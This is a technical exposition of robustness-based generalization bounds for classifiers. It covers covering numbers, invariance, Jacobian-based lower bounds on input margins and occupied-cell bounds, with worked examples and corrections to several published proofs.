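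The covering number is again under a square root and divided by n. If N(ρ) = (C/ρ)ᵏ with k > 2, the integral is roughly proportional to ε^(1−k/2). The two terms balance when ε is about n^(−1/k), so the bound shrinks at that rate. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) note in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* that n^(−1/p) is also the true rate for the p-dimensional unit cube when p ≥ 3. A Lipschitz constant of 1/γ multiplies the average by 1/γ, so the average becomes small only when n is well above (1/γ)ᵖ.

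Beyond that point, the robustness bound for a fixed margin shrinks faster, as 1/√n, because the 0-1 loss is constant on cells of width γ. Von Luxburg and Bousquet use a loss that changes gradually with the score, so ever smaller cells affect their bound as n grows. Gottlieb and colleagues note that this gradual loss can greatly overstate the error rate, and they bound the error rate directly.

Their bounds use the doubling dimension, the smallest D such that any ball can be covered by 2ᴰ balls of half its radius. A space of diameter Δ fits in one ball of radius Δ. Halving the radius repeatedly until it is at most ρ gives a cover with at most (2Δ/ρ)ᴰ balls. This is the manifold formula with an explicit constant, C = 2Δ, and with D as the dimension. The densely wound curve from before has a large doubling dimension because the definition covers balls of every radius.

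Data can also lie near a low-dimensional set without lying on it. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* bounds the Rademacher average for such data in terms of the dimension of the nearby set and the distortion from moving the data there. A similar argument works for cells. If every input is within η of a manifold and balls of radius γ/2 − η cover the manifold, then enlarging the balls to radius γ/2 covers every input. The manifold bound therefore holds with γ − 2η in place of γ. A small η changes the bound little, but small noise in each pixel adds up over an image. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the pixel range moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.55 in Euclidean distance, so the margin would have to exceed 1.1 for this bound to apply.

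### Infinite covering numbers

In an infinite-dimensional space, a bounded set can have an infinite covering number. For example, there are infinitely many vectors with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each has length 1, and any two are √2 apart. P in the coin-flip construction can then be arbitrarily large, so a margin of 0.7 gives no guarantee. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* ties the learnability of all Lipschitz functions to total boundedness, meaning a finite covering number at every radius.

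Linear classifiers are much less flexible. If n such vectors are split evenly between two classes, the largest margin a linear classifier can achieve is 1/√n, so linear classifiers can't fit many random labels with a large margin.

In finitely many dimensions, a covering number can be infinite only if the inputs are unbounded. As described earlier, *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* handles this by covering only a large box and treating the samples outside it as exceptions. A larger box leaves out fewer samples but takes more pieces to cover. For example, if the inputs are ten independent standard normal numbers and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a box from −4 to 4 in each coordinate misses about 0.06 percent of inputs, and cells of width 0.2 divide it into 40¹⁰ pieces. Extending the box to ±5 reduces the missed share by a factor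 of about 100 and multiplies the number of pieces by about nine.

The neural estimators in that paper take m observations of d numbers each and return p parameters of a statistical model. These parameters are the labels, and because they are continuous, the cover has to include them too. Its dimension is therefore md + p, and each additional observation raises it by d. The paper calculates how many simulated training sets are needed to control the error from inputs outside the box. If the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, this number has to grow faster than log(1/η) to the power 2(md + p), where η is the target error. If the tails are heavier and follow a power law, it has to grow like 1/η to a power proportional to md + p.

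The paper's simulations required far less data. Each input has ten observations of five numbers, or 50 dimensions. Cutting each dimension once gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells, yet a regularized network trained on 1,000 simulated data sets approached the best possible error.

### The same bound for majority voting

Such results are hard to explain with a bound that uses nothing specific to networks. Majority voting within the cells of the 8 × 8 grid has ε = 0 and K = 128, as does a network with a margin above 0.2, so the bound is the same for both.

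In ten dimensions, the two methods can perform very differently. With 10,000 samples spread over the 1.1 trillion small cubes, nearly every sample is alone in its cube, so majority voting makes almost no training errors. But fewer than one new input in ten million falls into a cube with a training sample. For all other inputs, the rule returns a default class and is wrong about half the time. A network that learned the threshold on the first feature would make no errors at all. The theorem gives both methods the same vacuous bound because they differ only in cubes that contain no samples.

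### How invariance shrinks the cover

Some classifiers generalize from one cell to another, and the cover can take this into account. If a classifier in the ten-dimensional example ignores every feature except the first, its prediction is constant on a slab 0.2 wide in the first feature that spans the whole range of the other nine. Five slabs cover the cube, so K = 10, and with 10,000 samples the bound is 4.5 percentage points. If the relevant feature isn't known in advance, considering a partition into slabs for each of the ten features raises the bound only to 4.9 points.

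Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, develop this idea for transformations such as shifts and rotations. They describe the inputs as T transformed copies of a base set, one of which is the base set itself. An invariant classifier returns the same scores for an image and all its transformed versions. Each cell can then consist of a small piece of the base set and every transformed version of that piece, so only the base set needs covering. For transformations that preserve distances, such as rotations by 90 degrees, an ordinary input margin is enough. If a training image and a new image belong to the same cell, applying the training image's transformation to the new image's base version gives an image within γ of the training image. That image gets the same prediction as the training image, and by invariance so does the new image.

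Invariance can reduce the number of cells by up to a factor of T, and so the bound on the gap by up to √T. Sokolić and colleagues prove this for the case where images that have undergone different transformations are more than γ apart, so that no ball of radius γ/2 contains two of them, and no transformation brings two images closer together. In an example with four simple shapes on a 16 × 16 grid, there are 256 possible shifts, and the bound becomes 16 times smaller for small enough balls. But rotating a circle changes nothing, so invariance to rotation brings no gain for circles. For a classifier without training errors, the sharper bound is proportional to K, so it can shrink by the full factor of T.

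Sokolić and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST digits rotated by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which gives T = 2, 4 or 8. They compared a conventional convolutional network with one made invariant by averaging its outputs over all the rotations. The invariant network's generalization gap was about the same in all three cases, while the conventional network's gap grew with T. The ratio of the two gaps roughly followed √T. The theory does not guarantee this, because the ratio of two upper bounds need not equal the ratio of the gaps themselves. The conventional network did worse than √T suggests with few training samples and better with many. They conjecture that it learns to be partly invariant when it has enough data.

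Training can also encourage invariance directly. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, adding a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on a shifted or mirrored copy raised test accuracy from 93.65 to 94.50 percent with 50,000 training images, and from 76.74 to 79.08 percent with 5,000. All the networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly, so the higher test accuracy reflects a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

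Which transformations help most depends on the data. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) estimated the number of balls needed to cover a set of samples, using a distance that accounts for the samples' transformed versions. Of the transformations it compared, cropping reduced this number most for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For 800 samples from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D object models, changing the viewing angle reduced it most, by a clear margin.

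## Bounding a network's input margin through its Jacobian

The bounds so far take the margin γ as given. A deep network's class scores are easy to compute at any one input, but verifying the margin requires ruling out a change of prediction at every input around the sample.

The input margin of a ReLU network is hard to compute. As long as the same units are active, the scores are linear functions of the input, and a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary. But each set of active units has its own linear functions, and a network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets. The theorem needs a lower bound on the margin, and searching for small perturbations gives only an upper bound.

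Sokolić and colleagues derive a lower bound on the input margin from the network's Jacobian, which measures how quickly the scores change with the input. If the correct class scores far above the others at a sample and the scores cannot change quickly, the decision boundary must be some distance away.

### From output margin to input margin

Let f(x) be the list of class scores at input x, and J(x) the Jacobian there. Along the straight line from x to x′, the scores change at each point at the rate J · (x′ − x). Adding up these changes gives

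f(x′) − f(x) = J̄ · (x′ − x), where J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) dt.

J̄ is the average Jacobian along the segment. The identity is exact, and it also holds for ReLU networks, whose scores are continuous but not differentiable everywhere.

Now suppose that the network classifies x correctly as class y, with output margin m. Let x* be the nearest point where another class j ties with y. The score difference between y and j is at least m at x and 0 at x*, so it must fall by at least m on the way. This difference is the inner product of f with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so

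m ≤ √2 · |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ √2 · ‖J̄‖ · |x − x*|.

Here ‖J̄‖ is the spectral norm, and |x − x*| is the input margin. The norm of an average is at most the largest norm that enters it, so

input margin ≥ (m/√2) / (largest ‖J‖ on the segment).

The one-dimensional example from the first section had scores 2x − 1 and 0. At x = 0.8, the output margin is 0.6 and the Jacobian has norm 2, so the bound is 0.6/(2√2) ≈ 0.21, while the true margin is 0.3. The bound is smaller by a factor of √2 because it allows for both scores changing toward each other, and in this example only one changes.

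Sokolić and colleagues define the "score" of a sample as √2 · m, where m is the output margin, but it should be m/√2 because their proof requires a vector of length 1. For example, let the two class outputs be the coordinates of the input, f(x) = x, so that J has norm 1 everywhere. The sample (1, 0) has output margin 1, and its distance to the boundary x₁ = x₂ is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The factor 1/√2 gives a bound equal to this distance, while the printed factor gives 1.41, which is twice the distance. On data with intrinsic dimension k, doubling the margin makes the number of cells too small by a factor of about 2ᵏ.

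Their proof also assumes that the nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up class at x. It can be the one with another class, but the inequality still holds because m is the smallest score difference.

### What each version of the bound loses

Sokolić and colleagues give four versions, each with a larger denominator than the one before and therefore a smaller guaranteed margin.

| Divide m/√2 by | Information needed | What the step loses |
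|---|---|---|
| The largest ‖J‖ within one margin of the sample | The Jacobian around each sample | The steepest place and direction may not lie on the way to the boundary |
| The largest ‖J‖ over the convex hull of the inputs | The Jacobian everywhere | The network may be much less steep near this sample |
| The product of the layers' spectral norms | The weights | One layer may shrink what another stretches |
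| The product of the layers' Frobenius norms | The sum of squared weights in each layer | A layer may stretch many directions without stretching any of them much |

The loss in the first row can be large. In the one-dimensional example, suppose half of the rise from 0 to 0.6 occurs over a length of 0.003, where the slope is 100. The boundary is still 0.3 away, but the bound drops to about 0.004.

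This version is also circular, because it requires checking the Jacobian in a ball whose radius is the unknown margin. One can avoid this by choosing any radius r and bounding the Jacobian in the ball of that radius. If the nearest boundary point lies in the ball, so does the segment from the input to that point, and the inequality applies. Otherwise the margin is at least r. The margin is therefore at least the smaller of r and (m/√2)/(largest ‖J‖ in the ball).

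The convex hull of the inputs is the smallest set that contains all of them and the line segment between any two of its points. The proof needs the whole hull because the line between two photographs passes through blends of them that no camera would produce. The bound therefore depends on the network's behaviour at these blends, even though a change of prediction there does not reduce the margin. Sokolić and colleagues also prove a version that follows curves inside the data manifold and measures distance along them. At equal radius, this version needs at least as many balls to cover the manifold, because distance along the manifold is never shorter than the straight line and each ball therefore contains no more points. Sokolić and colleagues expect that fewer balls may be enough, but any gain has to come from the margin, which can be larger in this distance.

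The norm of J can be bounded using the weights because, by the chain rule, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies an activation function, its Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by the activation's slope at that unit. That slope is at most 1 for ReLU and tanh and at most 1/4 for the sigmoid, so the norm of the layer's Jacobian is at most ‖W‖. Pooling layers do not increase the bound if their windows do not overlap.

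The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the spectral norm of the whole network. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, their composition is the identity map. The sample (1, 0) still has a margin of 0.71, but each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100 and the lower bound on the margin is 0.007. In the manifold bound, underestimating the margin by a factor of 100 raises the required number of samples by a factor of 100ᵏ, which is 10²⁶ for k = 13, the lowest estimate for CIFAR-10 by Pope and colleagues.

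Only the two weight-based versions are both easy to compute and guaranteed to hold. Finding the largest Jacobian norm in a ball requires another search over all nearby inputs, and checking a sample of points can miss the one where the norm is largest. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is also computationally hard, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

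### Two corrections for softmax networks and constraints

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the raw scores, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sokolić and colleagues take these numbers as the network's outputs and show that the softmax Jacobian has norm at most 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the exact maximum is 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends this constant to a family of distances. Sokolić and colleagues bound the norm by the largest value of p(1 − p) + p · (sum of the other probabilities), where p is the probability of one class, and then replace the sum by 1. Using the sum's exact value, 1 − p, gives 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/2.

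This correction doubles the two weight-based bounds for softmax networks, which happens to cancel the misplaced √2, so both are valid as printed. The two bounds that use the actual Jacobian are still too large by a factor of two. If the last layer is linear, all four bounds are too large by that factor.

The printed conditions for reaching a desired margin have a separate error. To guarantee a margin above γ, the norm must be less than (m/√2)/γ. Sokolić and colleagues print "norm < γ · score", which would allow a steeper network when a larger margin is required. At γ = 2, the identity map at (1, 0) satisfies the printed condition, 1 < 1.41, even with the corrected score of 0.71, although its margin is only 0.71. It fails the correct condition, 1 < 0.35.

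### In what sense depth and width drop out

Sokolić and colleagues conclude that the generalization gap can be independent of a network's depth and width. This holds for the Jacobian versions of the bound, which depend only on the function the network computes, so a shallow network and a deep one that compute the same function get the same bound. The weight-based versions can give them different bounds, as the example of the two layers that cancel each other shows.

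Depth can still affect the bound through the size of the norms. Across twenty layers, the product of the spectral norms is about 3,300 if each norm is 1.5, but only 1 if each norm is 1. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes regimes in which the Jacobian's norm grows or vanishes exponentially with depth, and one in which it changes more slowly.

Orthogonal weight matrices are the clearest case of depth independence. They preserve lengths, so each has spectral norm 1, and the product of these norms is 1 for any number of layers. The Frobenius norm of an M × M orthogonal matrix is √M, so with M = 784 and four layers, the last version of the bound divides by 28⁴, or about 615,000. An earlier bound for ReLU networks that Sokolić and colleagues use for comparison also contains a factor that doubles with every layer.

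But a network of this kind cannot increase the distance between samples from different classes. If two such samples both have output margin m, each has an input margin of at least m/√2, so the two inputs must be at least √2 · m apart. The guarantee is therefore independent of depth only if the data have this separation.

In a residual network, each block adds its output φ(x) to its input x, so the block's Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of φ, and its norm is at most 1 + ‖J_φ‖. For twenty blocks with ‖J_φ‖ = 0.5, the product of these bounds is again about 3,300. Multiplying out the blocks' Jacobians turns the network's Jacobian into a sum over all routes through the network, where each route passes through some blocks and skips the rest. Luo and colleagues derive a similar sum for networks with arbitrary skip connections.

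The global versions do not apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their self-attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying them, so the Jacobian grows with the size of the input. Luo and colleagues note that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It does have one within any bounded region, so a bound based on the neighbourhood of each sample is still possible.

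Another way to shorten the product is to start in the middle of the network. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses a bound in which the only Lipschitz constants are those of the layers after some layer k, taken together, and of the best possible predictor at the same layer. This shortcut does not carry over directly to Xu and Mannor's theorem, because the earlier layers are learned from the training samples, so cells built from their outputs would depend on those samples too.

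### The earlier bound through sums of weights

Xu and Mannor had already applied their theorem to a network with L layers and a single output, but with the absolute difference between the output and the label as the loss. They assume that the activation function changes by at most β times the change in its input, and that the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most α.

If no unit in one layer changes by more than t, no unit in the next layer changes by more than αβt. A change of at most γ in every input feature therefore changes the output by at most (αβ)ᴸγ, and Xu and Mannor use this bound as ε for cells of width γ. The bound does not depend on the number of units in a layer, because α limits the sum of the weights however many there are, but it grows with the number of layers when αβ is greater than 1.

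The formula is correct for class labels if the cells are too narrow to contain two different labels. For continuous labels, it omits the variation of up to γ in the label within a cell, so ε should be ((αβ)ᴸ + 1)γ. For example, if all of a network's weights are zero, its output is constant and the formula gives ε = 0, but the loss still changes with the label. Xu and Mannor include the extra term in their linear regression example.

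Covering the input region takes far fewer cells with the 0-1 loss than with a gradual loss. Suppose αβ = 2 and L = 5, so the output changes at most 32 times as much as the input. With a gradual loss, reaching ε = 0.1 then takes cells of width 0.003. If the network classifies by the sign of its output, and every training output is at least 0.8 away from zero, every sample has a margin of at least 0.8/32 = 0.025. Under the 0-1 loss, cells just under that width give ε = 0. These cells are about eight times as wide, so covering a ten-dimensional region takes about a billionth as many.

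### A penalty on the Jacobian

The margin bound is a reason to train a network to have large output margins and a small Jacobian. The usual training loss already rewards large output margins, so Sokolić and colleagues add a penalty on the Jacobian. The penalty is the average over the training samples of ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of J(xᵢ). They use the Frobenius norm because the spectral norm would require a singular value decomposition for every sample. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is still at most three times the spectral norm, because the Jacobian of the softmax outputs has rank at most nine.

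The penalty measures the Jacobian at the training samples, while the bound in the theorem depends on the Jacobian's largest value around them. These can differ because a network can be flat at every sample but very steep a short distance away.

A softmax layer makes this likely, since its outputs barely change once one of them is close to 1. With logits 10x₁ and 10x₂, the sample (1, 0) is still 0.71 from the boundary. The Jacobian of the softmax outputs has a norm of about 0.0009 at the sample, and dividing by it would give a margin of about 780. At the boundary the norm is 5, which gives the valid bound of 0.14. Doubling the logits doesn't move the boundary but reduces the norm at the sample to below 10⁻⁷, so a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident.

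Using the logits instead of the softmax outputs avoids this problem. In the example, the logits' Jacobian has norm 10 everywhere and the output margin is 10, so the bound is exactly 0.71. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) penalize the Jacobian of the logits and report better generalization in image classification than with earlier Jacobian penalties. They estimate the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the norm of the steepest gradient of any class score. This norm can also bound the input margin, because the difference between two scores changes at most twice as fast as the steeper of them. The input margin is therefore at least m divided by twice the largest row length near the sample.

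### What the penalty does to accuracy

Sokolić and colleagues tested the penalty on several image collections. For MNIST, the table compares the penalty with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, on a four-layer network. The first CIFAR-10 network has nine convolutional layers with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training. The second is a 22-layer residual network.

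| Data and network | Training samples | Test accuracy without the penalty (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-10, batch-normalized | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 |
| CIFAR-10, batch-normalized | 10,000 | 76.35 | 80.57 |
| CIFAR-10, batch-normalized | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.69 | 62.79 |
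| CIFAR-10, residual | 10,000 | 71.79 | 78.70 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, augmented data | 50,000 | 93.34 | 94.32 |

The penalty helped in every row, and it helped most with few samples. A further test used fully connected networks and averaged results over five random training sets. In that test, a four-layer MNIST network trained with the penalty on 20,000 samples matched one trained with weight decay on 50,000.

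The full penalty is slow to compute because it requires a separate gradient for every class and sample, and it made training on MNIST ten times slower. For the residual networks, Sokolić and colleagues used a faster version that picks one output at random for each sample and penalizes that output's gradient with respect to each layer's input. This version increased training time on ImageNet by 58 percent.

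The ImageNet results also include training accuracy, so the change in the gap can be divided between training and test accuracy. Without data augmentation, the penalty reduced the gap of an 18-layer residual network from 61.53 to 23.83 percentage points. Training accuracy fell from 89.82 to 59.52 percent, which accounts for 30.3 points of the 37.7-point reduction, and test accuracy rose from 28.29 to 35.69 percent, which accounts for the other 7.4. The fall in training accuracy suggests that the network did not reduce the penalty merely by becoming more confident. With augmentation, the gap was 13.14 points without the penalty and 12.03 with it.

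Another experiment tested a case that the theorem does not cover, where the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. It used the LaRED collection, which contains depth images of 81 hand gestures. Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty on 50,000 images of six people reached 97.54 percent accuracy on new images of the same people, but only 46.78 percent on images of four other people. Networks trained with weight decay reached 97.18 and 45.12 percent, so the Jacobian penalty did little to close the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

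A large recent comparison found smaller effects. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, trained small fully connected networks 960 times on eight data sets, with six kinds of regularization. The proposed penalty sums the squared Frobenius norms of each layer's Jacobian at the training samples. It reached an average test accuracy of 76.70 percent, compared with 76.27 percent without regularization and 76.36 percent with a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Its lead over dropout, which switches off random units during training, was not statistically significant. Its largest gain, 1.29 points over the average of the alternatives, was on only 3,500 MNIST images with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

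These results support the Jacobian penalty as a practical method, especially with few samples, but they are weak evidence for the bound. None of the experiments measures an input margin or compares the generalization gap that the bound guarantees with the observed one, and a penalty can improve test accuracy for reasons unrelated to the number of cells.

### Networks of different depth and width

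In one experiment, Sokolić and colleagues compared the versions of the bound more directly by training fully connected networks with two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images. The hidden layers had between 784 and 4,704 units. The only regularization was weight normalization, which gives every row of a weight matrix length 1. Every configuration reached 100 percent training accuracy except one, which reached 99.6 percent. Test accuracy rose with both depth and width, so the deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy.

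The Frobenius version predicts the reverse. A normalized matrix with 784 rows has Frobenius norm 28, so going from two layers to five multiplies the product of the norms by 28³, or about 22,000. The output margins also grew, but far too little to compensate. The spectral norms were much smaller but still above 1 in every network, so their product also grew with depth.

The largest Jacobian norm on the training set did follow the gap, falling as the networks became deeper and wider. Sokolić and colleagues offer this as a reasonable explanation for the better generalization. But the networks in the same experiment had also become very confident. In the deeper ones, the smallest output margin on the training set was close to 1, the maximum for softmax outputs, so every training sample lay where the softmax is nearly flat and the Jacobian would be small even if a decision boundary were nearby.

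The largest Jacobian norm on the test set rose with depth. This rules out the convex-hull version as an explanation, because its denominator must also cover the test images. The first version depends on the norm within one margin of the training samples, which the test-set result does not settle. Testing that version would require the largest Jacobian norm in a ball around each training sample, or a valid upper bound on it.

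### Recent measurements

Newer work shows how much the global and local quantities can differ. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the true Lipschitz constant from below by the largest Jacobian norm found on data and from above by the product of the layers' norms. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while limiting the norms of all weight matrices. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2 percent of the next tokens in internet text. Matching the 39.4 percent accuracy of an unconstrained baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. In that network, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The network operates far from the worst case that the product of norms allows, and dividing by 10²⁶⁴ makes the margin bound too small to be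 useful.

Their smaller CIFAR-10 networks differed in robustness but had similar test accuracy. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, and both classified about 45 percent of the test images correctly. The constrained network kept more of its accuracy under adversarial perturbations, so it probably had larger input margins on many images. However, a margin bound uses the ratio of output margin to steepness, and the constrained network also gave the correct class a lower probability on average.

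Jacobians measured on data follow test error more closely. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) finds the same rise and fall in an empirical Lipschitz constant for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also proves that when the loss has a small gradient with respect to the weights, its gradient with respect to the input is also limited, by a factor that depends on the first layer. Training that ends where the loss is insensitive to the weights may therefore also make the loss less sensitive to the input.

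*Neural Expansion* (2026) replaces the bound based on the single worst direction with a separate lower bound for each direction on how far one can move from a sample before the prediction changes. To get each bound, it subtracts an allowance for curvature from the output margin and divides the result by a multiple of the Jacobian's stretch in that direction. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, only 10 to 15 directions had a stretch clearly above zero, and more than 99.5 percent had almost none.

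This is partly because ten class scores can respond to at most ten independent directions at any one input, so at least 3,062 of the 3,072 directions leave them unchanged to first order, even in an untrained network. The bound also assumes that the curvature error stays below a fixed limit along the whole path, which is harder to satisfy on longer paths.

The shortest distance determines the margin, so long distances in most directions do not increase it. If the flat directions were the same at every sample, the cells could be long in those directions and fewer would be needed, as with the slabs for a classifier that uses only one of ten features. If the flat directions vary from sample to sample, they are known only after training, but the cells must be fixed before it.

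*Neural Expansion* also tests whether changing these distances affects accuracy. Training an MNIST network to classify perturbed inputs correctly raised the average distance from 1.87 to 1.94 and test accuracy from 87.38 to 89.04 percent. Training it to misclassify perturbed inputs reduced the distance to 1.50 and accuracy to 75.18 percent. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, showed the same pattern. The drop is hard to interpret because the second procedure teaches the network wrong answers close to real images, which would reduce accuracy whether or not margins matter. The gain is better evidence, but training on correctly labelled perturbed images also works as data augmentation.

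## Counting only the cells that contain data

The theorem's bound depends on the total number of cells, K, although nearly all of them are empty in the ten-dimensional example. Xu and Mannor left open whether one could reduce this dependence. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of cells that contain data largely replaces K.

### The occupied-cell bound

Let T be the number of cells that hold at least one training sample, and let L = ln(2K/δ). If an algorithm is (K, ε)-robust, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

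expected error − training error ≤ ε + M′ · ((√2 + 1) √(TL/n) + 2TL/n).

Here M′ is the largest loss of the learned classifier on any possible sample. Xu and Mannor's M is the largest loss of any classifier the algorithm might have returned. M can be much larger than M′ for a loss such as the squared error. Under the 0-1 loss, both are 1 if the learned classifier can make a mistake.

K now appears only inside a logarithm. One must still fix the partition before drawing the data, but need not know which cells the data will occupy. The value of the bound is therefore unknown until the training set is drawn. The bound limits how far the expected error can exceed the training error, but not how far it can fall below it.

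### How the proof handles empty cells

Xu and Mannor's proof covers all 2ᴷ sets of cells, which puts K ln 2 under the square root. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat the K cells one at a time, so their union bound costs only ln K. This works because the frequency of an unlikely cell varies little. The share of samples in a cell of probability p has a standard deviation of at most √(p/n), and with high probability every cell satisfies

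pᵢ − nᵢ/n ≤ √(2pᵢL/n).

The sum of these limits is proportional to Σ √pᵢ. With 100 equally likely cells, Σ √pᵢ is √100 = 10. If one cell has probability 0.99 and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about 2.

The probabilities pᵢ are unknown, however, and without them the best general bound on the sum is again √K. The proof therefore treats occupied and empty cells separately. Over the T occupied cells, Σ √pᵢ is at most √T by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Bounding the empty cells one by one could still contribute as much as √(K − T). But the sample frequencies of the occupied cells sum to 1, so the total probability of the empty cells equals the occupied cells' total sample frequency minus their total probability. Bounding this difference over the T occupied cells therefore also bounds the total probability of the empty cells, however many there are.

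The printed proof contains an error at this point. It uses δ/(2K) as an upper bound on the probability that an occupied cell's share of the sample exceeds pᵢ by more than √(pᵢL/n), but the tail inequality it relies on gives only the weaker bound (δ/(2K))^(1/4). With 100 equally likely cells, δ = 0.05 and large n, the actual probability is about 0.002, which is about eight times δ/(2K).

The theorem survives, because the earlier method of counting sets of cells gives a better limit on the empty ones. There are (K choose T) sets of T cells, so by a union bound over all sets of all sizes, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the empty cells have a total probability of at most

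(ln(K choose T) + ln(2K/δ)) / n.

This is at most 2TL/n, which the bound already contains. The empty cells therefore add no separate square-root term, and the factor √2 + 1 decreases to √2.

### Why this does not contradict the √K lower bound

Qian and colleagues showed that the total mismatch between cell frequencies and probabilities can grow with √K. In their example, the K cells are equally likely and n is large, so every cell contains samples and T = K. The occupied-cell bound is then proportional to √(K ln(2K/δ)/n), which is larger than the old bound and therefore consistent with the √K result. Kawaguchi and colleagues improve on the old bound only when the probability is spread unevenly across cells, and they use the training set to determine whether it is.

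They also give a condition under which T stays small. Number the cells from the most to the least probable, and suppose that for some constants C, α and β, the k-th cell has probability at most C exp(−(k/β)^α). If α ≥ 1 and ln n ≥ max(1, 2/α), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

T ≤ β (ln n)^(1/α) + C(e − 1)β/α + ln(1/δ).

For α = 1, T grows only logarithmically with n. The proof counts the β ln n most probable cells as occupied. The remaining cells have a total probability of at most Cβ/n, so on average they receive at most Cβ samples. With β = 10, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on T is 112 for 10,000 samples and 158 for a million.

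K does not appear in this limit, but the size of the cells still matters through β. In one of their examples, p coordinates of the input vary freely and the remaining d − p hardly vary. For cells of width ν, K is of order (2/ν)^(d+1), while T is of order (2/ν)^(p+1) once n is large enough. The bound therefore adapts to the intrinsic dimension without requiring the low-dimensional set to be identified, as the manifold bound of Sokolić and colleagues does. Halving the cell width still roughly doubles the number of cells the data can occupy for each freely varying dimension.

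### The running example again

Suppose that the 10,000 samples in the two-dimensional example fall into only ten of the 128 cells. With δ = 0.05, L = ln(5,120) ≈ 8.54, and the bound on the gap is

2.414 · √(10 · 8.54/10,000) + 2 · 10 · 8.54/10,000 ≈ 0.223 + 0.017 = 0.240.

This is worse than the old bound of 0.135. The new bound is smaller only if the samples occupy three cells or fewer. With more cells than that, the larger constant and the logarithm raise the bound more than ignoring the empty cells lowers it.

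In ten dimensions, T = 10 if all inputs lie on a line parallel to the first axis, with one class below 0.3 and the other above 0.7. The line passes through five occupied cubes on each side. L rises to 32.1, and the bound is 0.50, whereas the old bound is vacuous. If one knew about the line in advance, five pieces of length 0.2 would cover it, and the old bound would be 0.045. Not knowing where the data lie therefore raises the bound by about 45 percentage points.

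The table also includes the case from the earlier section where the two classes fill the strips of the unit square left of 0.3 and right of 0.7, occupying 48 cells.

| Data (n = 10,000) | K | T | Old bound | Occupied-cell bound | With √2 in place of √2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ten occupied cells | 128 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.240 | 0.148 |
| Square, two filled strips | 128 | 48 | 0.135 | 0.571 | 0.368 |
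| Ten dimensions, on a line | 2.2 × 10¹² | 10 | vacuous | 0.497 | 0.318 |
| Ten dimensions, spread over the cube | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 10,000 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

In the last row, the bound falls from about 17,000 to about 78. It is still uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

### How many samples an occupied cell needs

The bound without ε depends only on the ratio TL/n and is below 1 only if TL is less than about 0.106n. In the ten-dimensional example, this requires an average of about 300 samples per occupied cell with the original constant, or about 170 with the smaller one. In the two-dimensional example, it requires 80 with the original constant.

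A margin argument tends to produce the opposite situation, because the cells must be narrower than the margin. For CIFAR-10, a classifier that fits all the true labels has a margin of at most 0.106 in the largest-difference distance, so its cells must be narrower than 0.106. Random-label measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that hardly any two training images are within that distance of each other. Nearly every image then has a cell to itself, so T is close to n and the bound is vacuous for any K.

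A better proof would not help much when nearly every sample is alone in its cell. Suppose we draw 10,001 samples, choose one at random as the new sample, and train on the others. The new sample lands in an empty cell exactly when it is alone in its cell among all 10,001. If nearly all the samples are alone, then nearly all new samples will land in empty cells, where robustness does not constrain the classifier's behaviour.

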